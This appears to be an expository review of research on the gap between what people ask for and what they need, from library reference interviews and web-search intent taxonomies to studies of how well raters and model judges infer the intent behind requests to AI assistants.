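# What Research on Search Queries Teaches About Reading User Requests

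## Why do people's words differ from what they want?

Researchers in information retrieval study how to find the documents in a large collection that will help a particular person. Reference librarians help people find such documents by talking with them. Both groups have known for more than fifty years that people often ask for something different from what they want, and they have studied the difference through interviews, search records and experiments. Their findings are now relevant to AI assistants, which answer requests in ordinary language, and to agents, which are assistants that also take actions such as editing files or making purchases. An assistant has to act on some interpretation of each request, but it may not be able to tell from the words alone which interpretation is right.

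### How a search works

A search starts with an information need, which is something a person wants to find out or get done but has not yet put into words. The words they then give the search system are the query. The system uses an index, a record of which words occur in which documents, to score how well each document matches the query. It shows the results as a ranked list, with the best matches first. The person reads down the list and judges which results are relevant.

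People judge relevance against the need, though, and the system has only the query. Someone with a dripping kitchen tap might type "tap washer size". A page of washer sizes for beer taps matches every word but is useless, while a page headed "Why your faucet drips" might solve the problem without sharing a word with the query. Researchers usually grade a system by precision, the share of its results that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents it found, so both grades depend on a need the system can't observe directly.

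### Four levels of need

In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the librarian Robert Taylor distinguished four levels a need passes through as it becomes a query. One of his cases can illustrate all four. An inquirer asked a library for a copy of the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, and the request grew into research for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Taylor gives only the beginning and end of this story, so what happened in between is guesswork.

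The request might have begun as a manager's uneasy sense that the airlines were expanding and the firm was missing out. Taylor calls this the visceral need, which is real but unexpressed, and perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. Next comes the conscious need, an ill-defined area of indecision that a person can describe only in a rambling way. The manager might tell a colleague that the firm has always sold to the military, that somebody senior wants a paper on airlines, and that it is hard to see where to start. With more thought, this becomes a formalized need, a clear question about which parts of the commercial aviation market the firm could enter and who supplies them now. The last stage is the compromised need, in which the manager recasts the question to suit what a library has and asks for *Aviation Week*.

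Of the four, the compromised need is the easiest to mistake for the whole need, because it is short, definite and simple to fulfil. Taylor observed that inquirers who do not know the librarian well tend to open with such a request, sometimes even naming a particular item. A skilled librarian works back with them to the formalized need, or as far as the conscious one, and then forward again to a search the library can carry out.

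To do this, according to Taylor, a librarian tries to learn five things:

- the subject, and where its limits lie;
- why the person wants the information;
- who the person is, including what they already know and whether they have used the library before;
- how the inquiry fits the way the library organizes its files;
- what kind of answer the person will accept.

Taylor thought the reason for an inquiry was probably the most critical thing to learn, because it can change the whole inquiry. People who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they want it. Another inquirer in Taylor's article asked only whether a place with a certain name existed, and ended up with a search on rat repellents.

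Taylor drew the five items from taped interviews, sixty to ninety minutes long, with librarians and information specialists who served technical organizations. The longer report behind the article, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1967), thanks ten of them by name, from employers including RAND and Bell Laboratories, so the sample was probably about that size. Taylor did not interview the people who had brought them questions, so the claim that inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want rests on librarians' memories. Librarians may well remember best the requests that turned out unexpectedly. Taylor presents the claim as a truism of the profession, gives no rate, and says that no quantitative data on these conversations existed. Pikas (2007), who reviews the article as a classic in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, says it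 gives too little detail on how Taylor chose the participants and analysed their answers for anyone to judge the method.

Taylor brought the four levels to the interviews as a framework rather than deriving them from the interviews, a point that people who cite them often miss. *The process of asking questions* (Taylor, 1962) had set out the same four levels six years earlier, and the 1968 article cites that paper and a 1961 manuscript by James Perry for them. Taylor called the levels convenient points along a continuum.

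Hardly anyone tested the framework for the next fifty years. In *The language of information need* (2019), Ruthven reviewed some 300 papers that had cited Taylor since 2013 and found none with an empirical way of telling the levels apart. Ruthven then tried to create one using first posts from four British internet forums on diabetes, student finance, young motherhood and sexual health, with roughly 270 to 320 posts from each. Ruthven classed posts as formalized needs if they clearly stated what information the writer wanted, and as conscious needs if they didn't. A second coder, working on a tenth of the posts, agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On each forum, between about a third and just under half of the posts contained no clear statement of need.

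Those unclear posts also contained more words expressing anxiety and anger, and were more than twice as long, averaging 161 to 205 words depending on the forum, against 64 to 95 for the clear ones. Ruthven's explanation for the length is that people who do not know what they need also do not know which details matter, so they include everything. On these forums, then, a long request was usually not a well-specified one. This may not hold for search queries or instructions at work, because forum posts ask other people for help and their writers are often worried. Ruthven also could not study the visceral level, which by definition nobody writes down, or the compromised level, where people adapt their request to a particular search system.

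### Not knowing what one does not know

Taylor's levels describe how a need changes before it reaches the reference desk, but they don't quite explain why a person can't just state the need in full. *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) argues that people search because they face a problem and recognize that what they know is inadequate for solving it, a condition it calls an anomalous state of knowledge, or ASK. Specifying exactly what they need would often require the knowledge they lack. A gardener whose tomato leaves are curling can describe the leaves, but would have to suspect the compost already to ask about weedkiller residue in it.

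Belkin and colleagues criticized what they called the best-match principle, which nearly all search systems of the time used. It holds that the best response to a query is the document whose description most resembles it. This assumes that people can specify what they need. If the gardener's query mentions curling leaves and watering, pages about watering will rank first and the page about compost will rank low. The principle also treats a query as a short description of the ideal document. Belkin and colleagues thought this odd, because a document records what its author knows, while a query comes from what the searcher doesn't know.

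In the second part of the paper, Belkin and colleagues describe approaching everyone who came to a University of London search service during one month. Before any search, they asked these people to talk informally about their research, the problem behind the search and the information they hoped for. They recorded 27 such interviews, four of them with master's students from another university, and added eight written requests from the service's files. A program then turned each statement into a network of linked words. Each time two words occurred near each other, the program added 100/(1 + *r*) to the strength of their link, with *r* equal to 1 for adjacent words, 2 for words in the same sentence and 3 for words in neighbouring sentences. The researchers drew the forty strongest links, which should connect fewer words when the problem is well defined than when it is vague.

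Most of the webs sprawled. Only two of the 35 people, in the researchers' judgment, had a need that suited best-match retrieval.

That figure is easy to overinterpret. The researchers relied on their own intuition about what was "suited" and did not run best-match searches for the 35 to count the failures. The sample consisted mostly of researchers and clinicians who had gone to the trouble of visiting a specialist service, and such people bring harder problems than someone looking up a train time. Belkin and colleagues accept that people can sometimes specify precisely what they require. The study therefore supports the claim that unspecifiable needs are common among people with research problems, but it gives no rate for requests in general.

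Their practical advice is similar to Taylor's. Since people struggle to state what they need, a system should ask them to describe the problem instead, a practice they acknowledge was already familiar to reference librarians. In his 1968 article, Taylor even suggested that ELIZA, an early conversation program, might ask library users what they intended to do with the information. The program could make little use of the answer, but having to give one might help users think more clearly.

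People's needs also change as they search. Taylor had about twenty undergraduates each record one of their own searches. One wanted to know how a certain Philco amplifier worked inside a particular memory unit, ran out of sources that specific, and switched to asking how engineers analyse such amplifiers in general. The student had not settled on a final question when the search began, so even reading the student's mind at that point would not have revealed it.

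### Three gaps between words and wants

The literal reading of a request follows the words given, without adding or changing anything. The intended reading is the one the person had in mind, whether or not the words express it. The intent is the goal that led the person to make that particular request.

What people say can differ from what they want in three ways, and the librarians' cases include all three. The words may have several meanings, as when one of Taylor's librarians needed a few minutes to establish that a man asking about "contact terminals" meant wrapped terminals, not spring or soldered ones. The words may leave something out. An engineer who brings in three references and asks whether there are any more has not said how many more they want or how soon. Or the words may ask for something that won't meet the need, as the request for *Aviation Week* did if the manager expected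 one magazine to support a whole proposal.

All three can occur in a single short instruction to an agent, such as "delete the old reports in this folder". The folder might hold the only copy of the final 2019 annual report, a draft report from last Tuesday that was replaced by a corrected version on Friday, a 2018 report template that the person fills in every month, and some video recordings of meetings.

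"Old" can mean made long ago or replaced by something newer. The agent would remove the 2019 report and keep Tuesday's draft under the first meaning, and do the reverse under the second. A request like this, whose words have two or more distinct meanings, is ambiguous. Both readings are literal, so a rule of taking requests literally does not help the agent choose between them.

Even if "old" clearly refers to age, the instruction omits how old the files must be, whether to include subfolders, and whether to erase the files permanently or move them to a bin from which the person could recover them. The agent cannot delete anything without filling in these details, so it has no strictly literal reading to follow. Sometimes the context supplies them, as when a company rule requires staff to keep reports for five years. A request is underspecified when the request and its context together do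 not settle what should be done. Other omissions are harder to notice. The literal reading includes the 2018 template, which is an old file with "report" in its name, but the person never thought of it and would be dismayed to lose it. The agent could not tell from the wording that the literal reading differs from what the person intended.

Asking for the wrong means is a separate problem, because it can happen even when the agent understands the words perfectly. Suppose the person and the agent agree on exactly which reports to delete, and the person wants them deleted because the computer has warned that its disk is nearly full. The reports are text and take up a few megabytes, while the recordings take up many gigabytes. The agent deletes the right reports, which satisfies both the literal and the intended reading of the request, but the disk is still nearly full.

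Taylor called a request handled in this way a "command". The inquirer asks for a specific item, assuming it will meet the need, and once the item arrives the process ends, with the inquirer satisfied "by definition". It is usually impossible to tell from the command alone whether that assumption holds. The same seven words could come from someone who wants to stop colleagues from quoting outdated figures. For that person, moving the reports to an archive would work as well as deleting them, and the size of the recordings would not matter. A librarian would find out by asking what the deletion was for, though asking has its own drawbacks.

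## What kinds of goals do people bring to a search engine or an assistant?

A search engine that answers millions of queries a day can't ask what each one is for, as a librarian can. Researchers have instead tried to sort queries into a few broad kinds of goal, to help decide what sort of result to show. Most later work builds on the scheme Andrei Broder set out in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) after working at AltaVista, a leading search engine of the late 1990s.

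### Broder's three classes

Broder pointed out that people searching the web often want to reach a particular site or do something, whereas researchers in information retrieval had generally assumed that a person with a query lacked some information. Broder calls a query navigational when it is meant to reach a particular site that the person has visited before or assumes must exist. Someone who types "Greyhound Bus", for example, probably wants the bus company's home page. With an informational query, the person wants to read something on one or more web pages, such as an explanation of Scoville heat units. With a transactional query, the person wants a site where they can do something further, such as buy a camera or download a song.

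The classes matter because a good result for one can be a poor result for another. Suppose a search engine answers "Greyhound Bus" with ten excellent articles on the company's history. A judge who looked only at subject matter would give that page perfect precision, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted the company's home page. A navigational query usually has only one right result, though a few versions of the same site may be acceptable. For "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper, Broder would accept the Hebrew edition, the English edition or its American mirror, and considers a list of Israeli newspapers second best. For an informational query, such a list may be exactly what the person wants. Almost 15% of the AltaVista users in Broder's survey were looking for a collection of links on their topic.

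Results for transactional queries are the hardest to judge. Broder thought an assessor could perhaps say only whether a site was appropriate, because a general search engine usually lacked the information that mattered most to the person, such as the price of the goods or the quality of the pictures.

Broder also warned that nobody can infer a query's class with certainty from its words. A student writing an essay on American transport might also type "Greyhound Bus".

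### How common each kind of goal is

Broder first measured the three classes with a pop-up survey that AltaVista showed to random users between June and November 2001. About 10% responded, which produced 3,190 valid returns, and 24.5% said they wanted a specific website they already had in mind. Broder could not find a simple question to separate the other two classes, so the survey asked about two popular kinds of transaction, shopping online and downloading files. The answers put the transactional share at 23.8% or more. Broder then read 200 of the queries alongside the respondents' descriptions of what they wanted and raised the estimate to 36%, which left an estimated 39% as informational.

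Under 1% of the respondents' queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in AltaVista's log, so either the respondents or the searches they answered about were not typical.

For the second measurement, Broder took 1,000 random queries from a day's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and read and sorted the first 400 that remained. He classified 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30% as transactional, and did not explain the missing 2%. He called inferring intent from a query, as this method required, "usually a wild guess".

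Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used a computer program to classify more than 1.5 million queries. They found that over 80% were informational, about 10% were navigational and about 10% were transactional. Jansen and Spink (2007), in *The Effect on Click-through of Combining Sponsored and Non-sponsored Search Engine Results*, explain how the program worked and report similar results from one day's log of Dogpile, a site that combined results from several search engines. The researchers first sorted samples from seven logs by hand and looked for features that distinguished the classes. The program checks each query for navigational features, such as the name of a company or person, an ending like ".com", or fewer than three words. If it finds none, it looks for words associated with transactions, including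 "download", "buy" and "lyrics". It classifies any other query as informational, which Jansen and Spink call "the catchall by default".

Other researchers have found different shares. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, collected several earlier results, including those of Rose and Levinson (2004) and Lewandowski (2006), and added a large study of T-Online, a German search portal.

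| Data | How the queries got their labels | Navigational | Informational | Transactional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltaVista survey, 3,190 returns | Searchers' answers, partly extrapolated | 24.5% | 39% (estimate) | 36% (estimate) |
| AltaVista log, 400 queries | Reading by hand | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| AltaVista, about 1,500 queries that opened a session | Reading by hand, with clicks visible | 11–15% | 61–63% | 21–27% |
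| Three German search engines, 1,500 queries | Two people agreeing on each query | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Dogpile log, 4.2 million interactions | Program | 7.7% | 83.4% | 9.0% |
| T-Online, 49,919 queries | Two crowd workers per query | 27–42% | 22% | 11–39% |

### Why the shares disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the default class. Broder and Jansen's team both counted a query as informational if it was neither navigational nor transactional, but a person reading a log can recognize a transaction that a word list misses. Someone who typed "size 9 running shoes" was probably shopping. The query names no company and contains none of the program's example words for transactions, so the program would have counted it as informational unless "shoes" was on one of its lists. Every gap in the word lists adds to the informational share.

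The crowd workers at T-Online also had a leftover class called informational, and it came to only 22%. They could choose "commercial" and "local" as well as Broder's two other classes, and could give a query several labels, so less was left over. (The ranges in the table's last row run from queries on which both workers chose the label to queries on which at least one did.)

Researchers also classified similar queries differently. Broder gives "Don Knuth", a computer scientist's name, as an example of a navigational query, and the Dogpile program also treated people's names as navigational. Rose and Levinson thought most searches for people were not navigational, since someone who types a film star's name is unlikely to have one site in mind. The Dogpile program counted searches for lyrics and recipes as transactional, but someone who looks up lyrics may only read them, which would make the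 query informational by Broder's definition.

Studies even differ in what they count. Jansen and Spink's percentages are shares of logged interactions, which include clicks and views of further result pages as well as queries. A person who opened six pages about a disease would add more to the total than one who went straight to an airline's home page, which probably inflates the informational share. Rose and Levinson counted only the first query in each session. Jansen and Spink suggest that this may have skewed the earlier results, along with small samples and a reliance on AltaVista, whose users may not have been typical.

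Readers can also take different numbers from the same study. Jansen and Spink write that Broder's survey found about 73% of queries to be informational, but Broder's own estimate is 39%. The higher figure matches the share of respondents to the survey's first question who had no specific site in mind, which includes people who wanted to shop or download something.

The automatic study is large, but not necessarily the most trustworthy. Jansen and colleagues tested their program on 400 queries they had coded by hand, and its label matched theirs 74% of the time. If those 400 had roughly the mix of classes that the program reported, labeling every query informational would have matched more than 80% of the time. They say the intent behind the other 26% was vague or had several sides, and they recommend giving each query a probability for each class. The hand coding is also uncertain, because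 people often disagree about these labels.

People's habits may also have changed between 2001 and 2006, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell. The shares are therefore a poor starting estimate for a system interpreting an ambiguous query. The system would put the chance that the query is informational at about two in five based on Broder's survey, but at more than four in five based on the Dogpile log.

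### Finer classes for questions

In *Understanding User Goals in Web Search* (2004), Rose and Levinson kept Broder's outline but replaced "transactional" with "resource" and divided the classes further. A person looking for a resource might want to download it, be entertained by it, or interact with it. Informational goals included getting advice, finding a list of suggestions, and answering a question that has only one answer, which they called a directed-closed goal.

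These divisions turned out to be little help in sorting questions. Cambazoglu, Tavakoli and colleagues (2021), in *An Intent Taxonomy for Questions Asked in Web Search*, had five people label 1,000 questions that users had asked Bing. The labellers judged that 951 had a single clear intent, and 86.7% of these fell into the directed-closed class.

Cambazoglu and colleagues replaced it with sixteen classes based mainly on the kind of answer a person expects. Descriptions ("what is propylene kit") made up 38.7% of the questions, quantities ("cost of an ice cream truck") 25.0% and named entities ("who produced transformers") 14.3%. Some classes, such as calculation ("1/2 cups in tbsp"), hardly made sense for a search engine in 2001. These classes make it easier to judge whether an answer succeeds than "informational" does. A request for a quantity needs a number, a request for a process needs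 steps, and a well-written passage that contains neither would fail both. The labellers thought that a passage or something shorter could answer all but one of the questions whose answer length they classified. Broder considered a suitable page a good result, but a person asking one of these questions could do without a page.

These percentages cover only questions, so they can't be compared with Broder's figures, which cover all searches. Microsoft's assessors picked the questions from Bing's queries, mostly choosing well-formed ones, which excluded nearly all navigational queries. The sample included only one request for advice and two for an opinion.

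### What people ask of assistants

People ask assistants for advice. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations on consumer accounts, without researchers reading them. The three most common topics were practical guidance, seeking information and writing, which made up nearly 80% of conversations. Chatterji and colleagues single out writing as a difference between chatbots and traditional search engines, since a chatbot can produce the text itself.

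Researchers also classified ChatGPT messages by what the person wanted. According to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "Doing" (wanting the assistant to carry out a task, such as drafting a document), and 11% were "Expressing" (sharing thoughts or feelings without expecting any action). Doing made up 56% of work messages, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. About two-thirds of writing requests asked the assistant to edit, critique, translate or otherwise work on text the person had supplied.

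For a more recent paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Using the same three classes, the researchers found that the share of conversations in which people sought information fell only modestly over three years, and the share in which they delegated a task did not grow. The share classed as expressing rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. It also rose within individual users' histories, so the growth isn't just due to different people joining.

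The OpenAI study counted messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report shares of conversations, so the difference between 11% and a fifth is not evidence of growth between the two studies. Their participants did paid online piecework, two-thirds were men, and a smaller share held salaried office jobs than in the general adult population. Their conversations are therefore probably less often about work, and about different kinds of work, than those of office workers. The results also don't cover people who mainly use an assistant built into another product, such as WhatsApp or a search engine.

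Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found the platform's topic classes too coarse to show what people were trying to do. "Practical guidance," for example, can cover both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice. Using a program that grouped each country's conversations without fixed categories, they found uses that the standard classes had hidden, including Urdu–English translation in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil.

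### Letting a language model draw up the classes

Broder wrote the classes for web search himself, but a language model wrote the first draft of several schemes for assistants. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* (2023), Shah and colleagues derived five classes from logs of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search-based assistant: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) reports that two people checked these classes by discussing 30 segments of conversation. The 2024 paper then adapts the scheme to publicly shared ChatGPT logs and tests it in a survey of 411 people. One class it adds is "API usage", for requests made through a programming interface, but that is a means of access and could serve any goal.

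Microsoft's analysis of its workplace assistant, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), merges two sets of candidate classes, one drafted by a language model from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and the other based on product managers' suggestions. The top-level classes include information inquiry, content generation, ideation and planning, and programming assistance. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation, with three others as context because a prompt like "give me 10 more" would be impossible to classify alone.

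A model can label far more requests than a team of people could, but applying a set of classes consistently doesn't show that the classes match what people want. A model that drew up classes by topic, for example, would presumably sort requests by topic very reliably.

Some recent taxonomies still come from reading conversations or interviewing people. For *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) analyzed 1,193 conversations with AI systems by hand. Their taxonomy includes content creation and social interaction alongside information seeking, and has a separate class for messages about the conversation itself. *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026) bases its taxonomy on interviews with information desk workers, much as Taylor relied on librarians. It groups requests by the task behind them, but leaves out searches people do without going to a desk.

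### Tests of success for an assistant

Broder's most useful idea for assistants is that each kind of goal has its own test of success. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea directly, arguing that people with a factual question may expect a brief and accurate answer, while people who are brainstorming tend to want rich and original ones. For example, ten varied replies would suit someone naming a café but would irritate someone asking when the pharmacy closes.

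Broder's classes do not fit much of what people now ask for. Asking is close to an informational query, but Expressing matches none of the three classes, and Doing only looks like a transactional query. A person who typed "restaurant booking" into AltaVista wanted a site where they could book a table, and the search engine succeeded if it showed a suitable one. The person still chose the restaurant and saw the price before confirming. An agent told to book a table for four on Friday makes those choices for the person, and it fails if the restaurant costs twice what they can afford. A test of the agent therefore has to include details such as price, which Broder left out because a search engine had no access to them. Some of the agent's mistakes may also be hard to undo.

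*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) takes account of this difference by classifying conversations about money and health partly by how much authority the person gives the AI system. The system may only inform a decision (complex research), shape it (comparing products or drawing up a plan), or act (carrying out a task or setting up a recurring rule). All of Broder's queries would count as informing or shaping, since the search engine never made the purchase. The scheme assigns no level to creating content such as emails or code. That seems reasonable for a draft that the person will read first, but less so if an agent also sends the email.

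Editing needs its own test of success, because a good edit has to keep what the person wanted to keep. Suppose an applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks an assistant to make it better for a hospital job. The assistant returns a smoother letter without the sentence about three years of night shifts, which the applicant considered the main reason to hire them. The new letter may be better written, but the edit has failed. A web search doesn't carry this risk because it leaves the person's own work untouched. If two-thirds of writing requests involve text the person supplied, an assistant faces this risk in most of the writing requests it receives.

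Even when a class fits a request, you can infer little from it about why the person made the request. "Delete the old reports in this folder" counts as Doing whether the person wants to free up disk space or stop colleagues from quoting outdated figures.

Sometimes the assistant has to work out which class a request belongs to. A person pastes in a spreadsheet formula and writes, "Why does this give an error?" Read literally, this is Asking, and the right response is an explanation. A student preparing for an exam would want that explanation, but an accountant with a report due in ten minutes would probably want the corrected formula and might not read the explanation.

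## How well can an outsider tell what someone wanted?

The student and the accountant who ask why a formula gives an error each know which response they want, but anyone else has to infer it. Most figures on the frequency of each kind of search depend on similar inferences by people who did not type the queries. Developers who test assistants also rely on outsiders, either paid raters or other language models, to judge whether a response gave the user what they wanted.

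### Agreement between outsiders

Researchers often check such labels by having two outsiders label the same requests and measuring how often they agree. This tests reliability. Validity, which matters more here, is how well an outsider's labels match those of the person who made the request. Two outsiders can agree and both be wrong. For example, both might assume that the time of a search for "university library" doesn't matter, when the person searching wants to know whether the library is open tonight.

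Simple percentages also make labellers look better than they are, because two people choosing at random will sometimes pick the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two outsiders sort 100 queries by whether the searcher wanted to buy something:

| | Second outsider: buying | Second outsider: not buying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outsider: buying | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First outsider: not buying | 20 | 40 | 60 |
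| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 queries. The first outsider says "buying" 40% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance they would both say it on 20% of queries (0.4 × 0.5) and both say "not buying" on 30% (0.6 × 0.5). Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Researchers often call 0.4 or more "moderate" and 0.6 or more "substantial".

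Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose each outsider labels 10 of the 100 queries "buying", but only 2 queries get that label from both. They still agree on 84 queries because both rarely use the label, but chance alone would give 82, so kappa is only 0.11.

### Outsiders compared with searchers

The most direct test of validity for search queries is *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013). Eleven people installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google searches, and they occasionally labelled their queries from the previous 48 hours. In total, they labelled 605 queries on seven dimensions. Four of the researchers then labelled the queries as outsiders, using the same form, with at least two researchers per query.

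| What the label described | Kappa between outsiders | Kappa between outsider and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Broder's class (informational, navigational or transactional) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of result wanted, such as text or images | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Importance of a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Importance of time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Importance of place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
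| Specific fact or general information | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The outsiders agreed moderately well about whether time mattered to a query, but their answers matched the searcher's little better than chance. A researcher who had checked only whether outsiders agreed with each other would have accepted those labels. Agreement between outsiders reached 0.4 on four of the dimensions. Of those four, only topic and place also reached 0.4 for agreement with the searcher, both narrowly.

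The wording of the queries gave outsiders few clues about what searchers wanted. Only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word related to time. Searchers wanted images for 33 queries, including "photosynthesis", but none contained "image" or "picture". When the words give no hint, two outsiders will probably fall back on the same assumption, so they can agree even when they are wrong.

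Outsiders could have matched the searcher on most queries and still had a kappa of only 0.09 for Broder's classes, because the searchers' own labels were so lopsided. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) reports 546 informational, 70 navigational and 30 transactional labels, with some queries given more than one. The low kappa still suggests that outsiders were bad at spotting the navigational and transactional queries, which a search engine would need to treat differently.

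The study was also small, and all eleven searchers were academics or PhD students. They averaged 55 queries each with a standard deviation of 73, so a few people must have supplied a large share. The searchers labelled 250 of the queries as about computers. The researchers had designed the labels and were colleagues of the searchers, so strangers might well do worse.

### Can people label their own queries?

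Verberne and colleagues treated the searcher's label as the truth. The study of the German portal T-Online by Lewandowski and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. They had crowd workers label about 50,000 queries and surveyed 549 people who had just typed one of them. The searchers' and crowd workers' labels matched exactly for only 11% of the queries.

An exact match was hard to achieve because a query could have several labels. Compared separately, the labels matched for 85% of queries on whether the search was local, about 60% on whether it was commercial or transactional, and 45% on whether it was navigational. Both crowd workers called 68% of these queries navigational, but only 35% of searchers said they wanted a specific site they already knew.

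Many of the searchers' answers looked wrong. The researchers considered an answer implausible if, for example, someone typed "Facebook.com" but didn't say they wanted a particular site. One person, asked to describe the perfect result, wrote something like "to select intelligently". More than three-quarters of the responses failed at least one such check, and more than half still failed when the researchers ignored the written descriptions.

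Click data gave some support to the crowd workers' labels. The portal had recorded at least 100 clicks over 19 months for 24,807 of the queries. If people wanted one particular site, you would expect most of their clicks to go to the first result. Among the queries where at least 90% did, both crowd workers had chosen "navigational" for 81% and neither had for 5%. But click data combines many people's behaviour, and people tend to click the first result partly because it is first, so we can't tell from it what any one respondent wanted.

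Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that neither method was satisfactory. If searchers mislabel their own queries, the low validity figures in Verberne's study could be partly due to those errors, because even an outsider who judged every query correctly would disagree with the wrong labels.

But people can know what they want without knowing which of a researcher's categories it fits. Someone who types "Facebook.com" presumably knows where they are going, and may just have skimmed the pop-up survey that interrupted them. Verberne's searchers had agreed to take part, received written explanations of each label, and began with three reference queries. Their labels are probably better, although "how specific is your goal?" is hard to answer consistently, even about oneself.

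The plausibility checks also let outsiders overrule the searchers. One check rejected people who searched for eBay but did not report a commercial interest, which the survey described as looking for something they might want to acquire. Someone checking on a bicycle they were selling could have answered correctly and still failed. After the researchers removed the answers that failed these checks, the searchers' navigational share rose from 35% to 56%, much closer to the crowd workers' figure. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the checks removed people who typed a site's name without choosing "navigational".

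Another possibility, which Lewandowski and colleagues raise, is that some searchers did not yet know what they wanted. Belkin and colleagues had argued that this is common with research problems. Such searches may have no correct label.

A person's own account is still the best evidence of what they wanted, if they are asked a concrete question, but it is weaker evidence of how well a system did. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

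### Raters and model judges

People who label prompts for AI developers are in the same position as Verberne's four outsiders. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators who had only the prompts wrote a sentence on what each user was trying to do, and the researchers used these descriptions to train safety classifiers. A small language model's descriptions differed considerably from the annotators'. The researchers concluded that the model did not reliably recover the user's goal, but they had shown only that its descriptions differed from those of other outsiders.

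Outsiders can be quite reliable at identifying the kind of task in a prompt. In *SWE-chat* (2026), two of the authors sorted 90 prompts from real sessions with coding agents into seven kinds of intent, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. Outsiders are much less reliable at judging whether a person got what they wanted. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether conversations with assistants had completed the user's task, and their kappa was only 0.25. A model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.29 and 0.12.

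A model judge can look good in such comparisons only because the human raters do badly. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read pairs of conversations and chose which system the user would find more satisfying. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.19 and with two model judges at an average of 0.34. The higher agreement with the models doesn't show that the models judged correctly, because both they and the human raters were guessing what someone else would find satisfying.

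Only a few studies have compared an outsider's reading of a prompt with the writer's own. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) studied computer science students who spent four months building a web application with help from GPT-4. Before each conversation, the students had to state an intention, such as generating code or debugging, by choosing from a list or writing their own. Two of the researchers later labelled the prompts in 135 conversations.

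About a quarter of the first prompts didn't match the student's stated intention. If the researchers used each label about as often as the students did, chance agreement would be roughly 27% and kappa about 0.6. That is far better agreement than outsiders reached with Broder's classes, although the setting was narrower and the researchers knew what the students were building. Debugging was the easiest of the common intentions to recognize, with an 11% mismatch, perhaps because people paste in the faulty code or the error message. The mismatch was 37% for code generation.

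Agreement was lower over whole conversations, only 39% of which matched the student's stated intention throughout. Some of the mismatch must reflect real changes in what students wanted, because they could not update their stated intention once a conversation had begun, and the first mismatch usually came at the second prompt.

Wittig and colleagues think the mismatches arose because the students struggled to decide in advance what they wanted. Verberne and colleagues had blamed the same kind of mismatch on the outsiders. The student data fit either explanation. A student who chooses "generate code" and then asks how a login library works may be confused about their goal, or may be taking a sensible first step before asking for the code.

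Researchers know what a simulated user wants because they decide it. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model played users with various personalities and knew the full need behind each request. Two people then rated the results on a five-point scale, using the conversation, the final answer and the list of open browser tabs. Their ratings matched the simulated user's exactly only about 37% of the time. The simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful results from failures, so knowing the need did improve judgments. These findings don't show how accurately real users would rate the same results.

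Raters who see only the conversation can also mistake a pleasant exchange for a successful one. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated conversations in which agents attempted tasks. The agents had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate for the whole sample. The researchers also deliberately made some conversations worse, and the highest-rated of these was one they had cut off in the middle of the task.

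### When a model judge works

Language models aren't necessarily worse than people at inferring what someone else meant. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then compared their labels with those of strangers and five language models. Both the strangers and the models agreed poorly with the writers, with kappas between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion, but the models did better than the strangers on most emotions. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than other strangers. Labeling emotions in a post differs from interpreting a request, but both require an outsider to infer something that only the writer can confirm.

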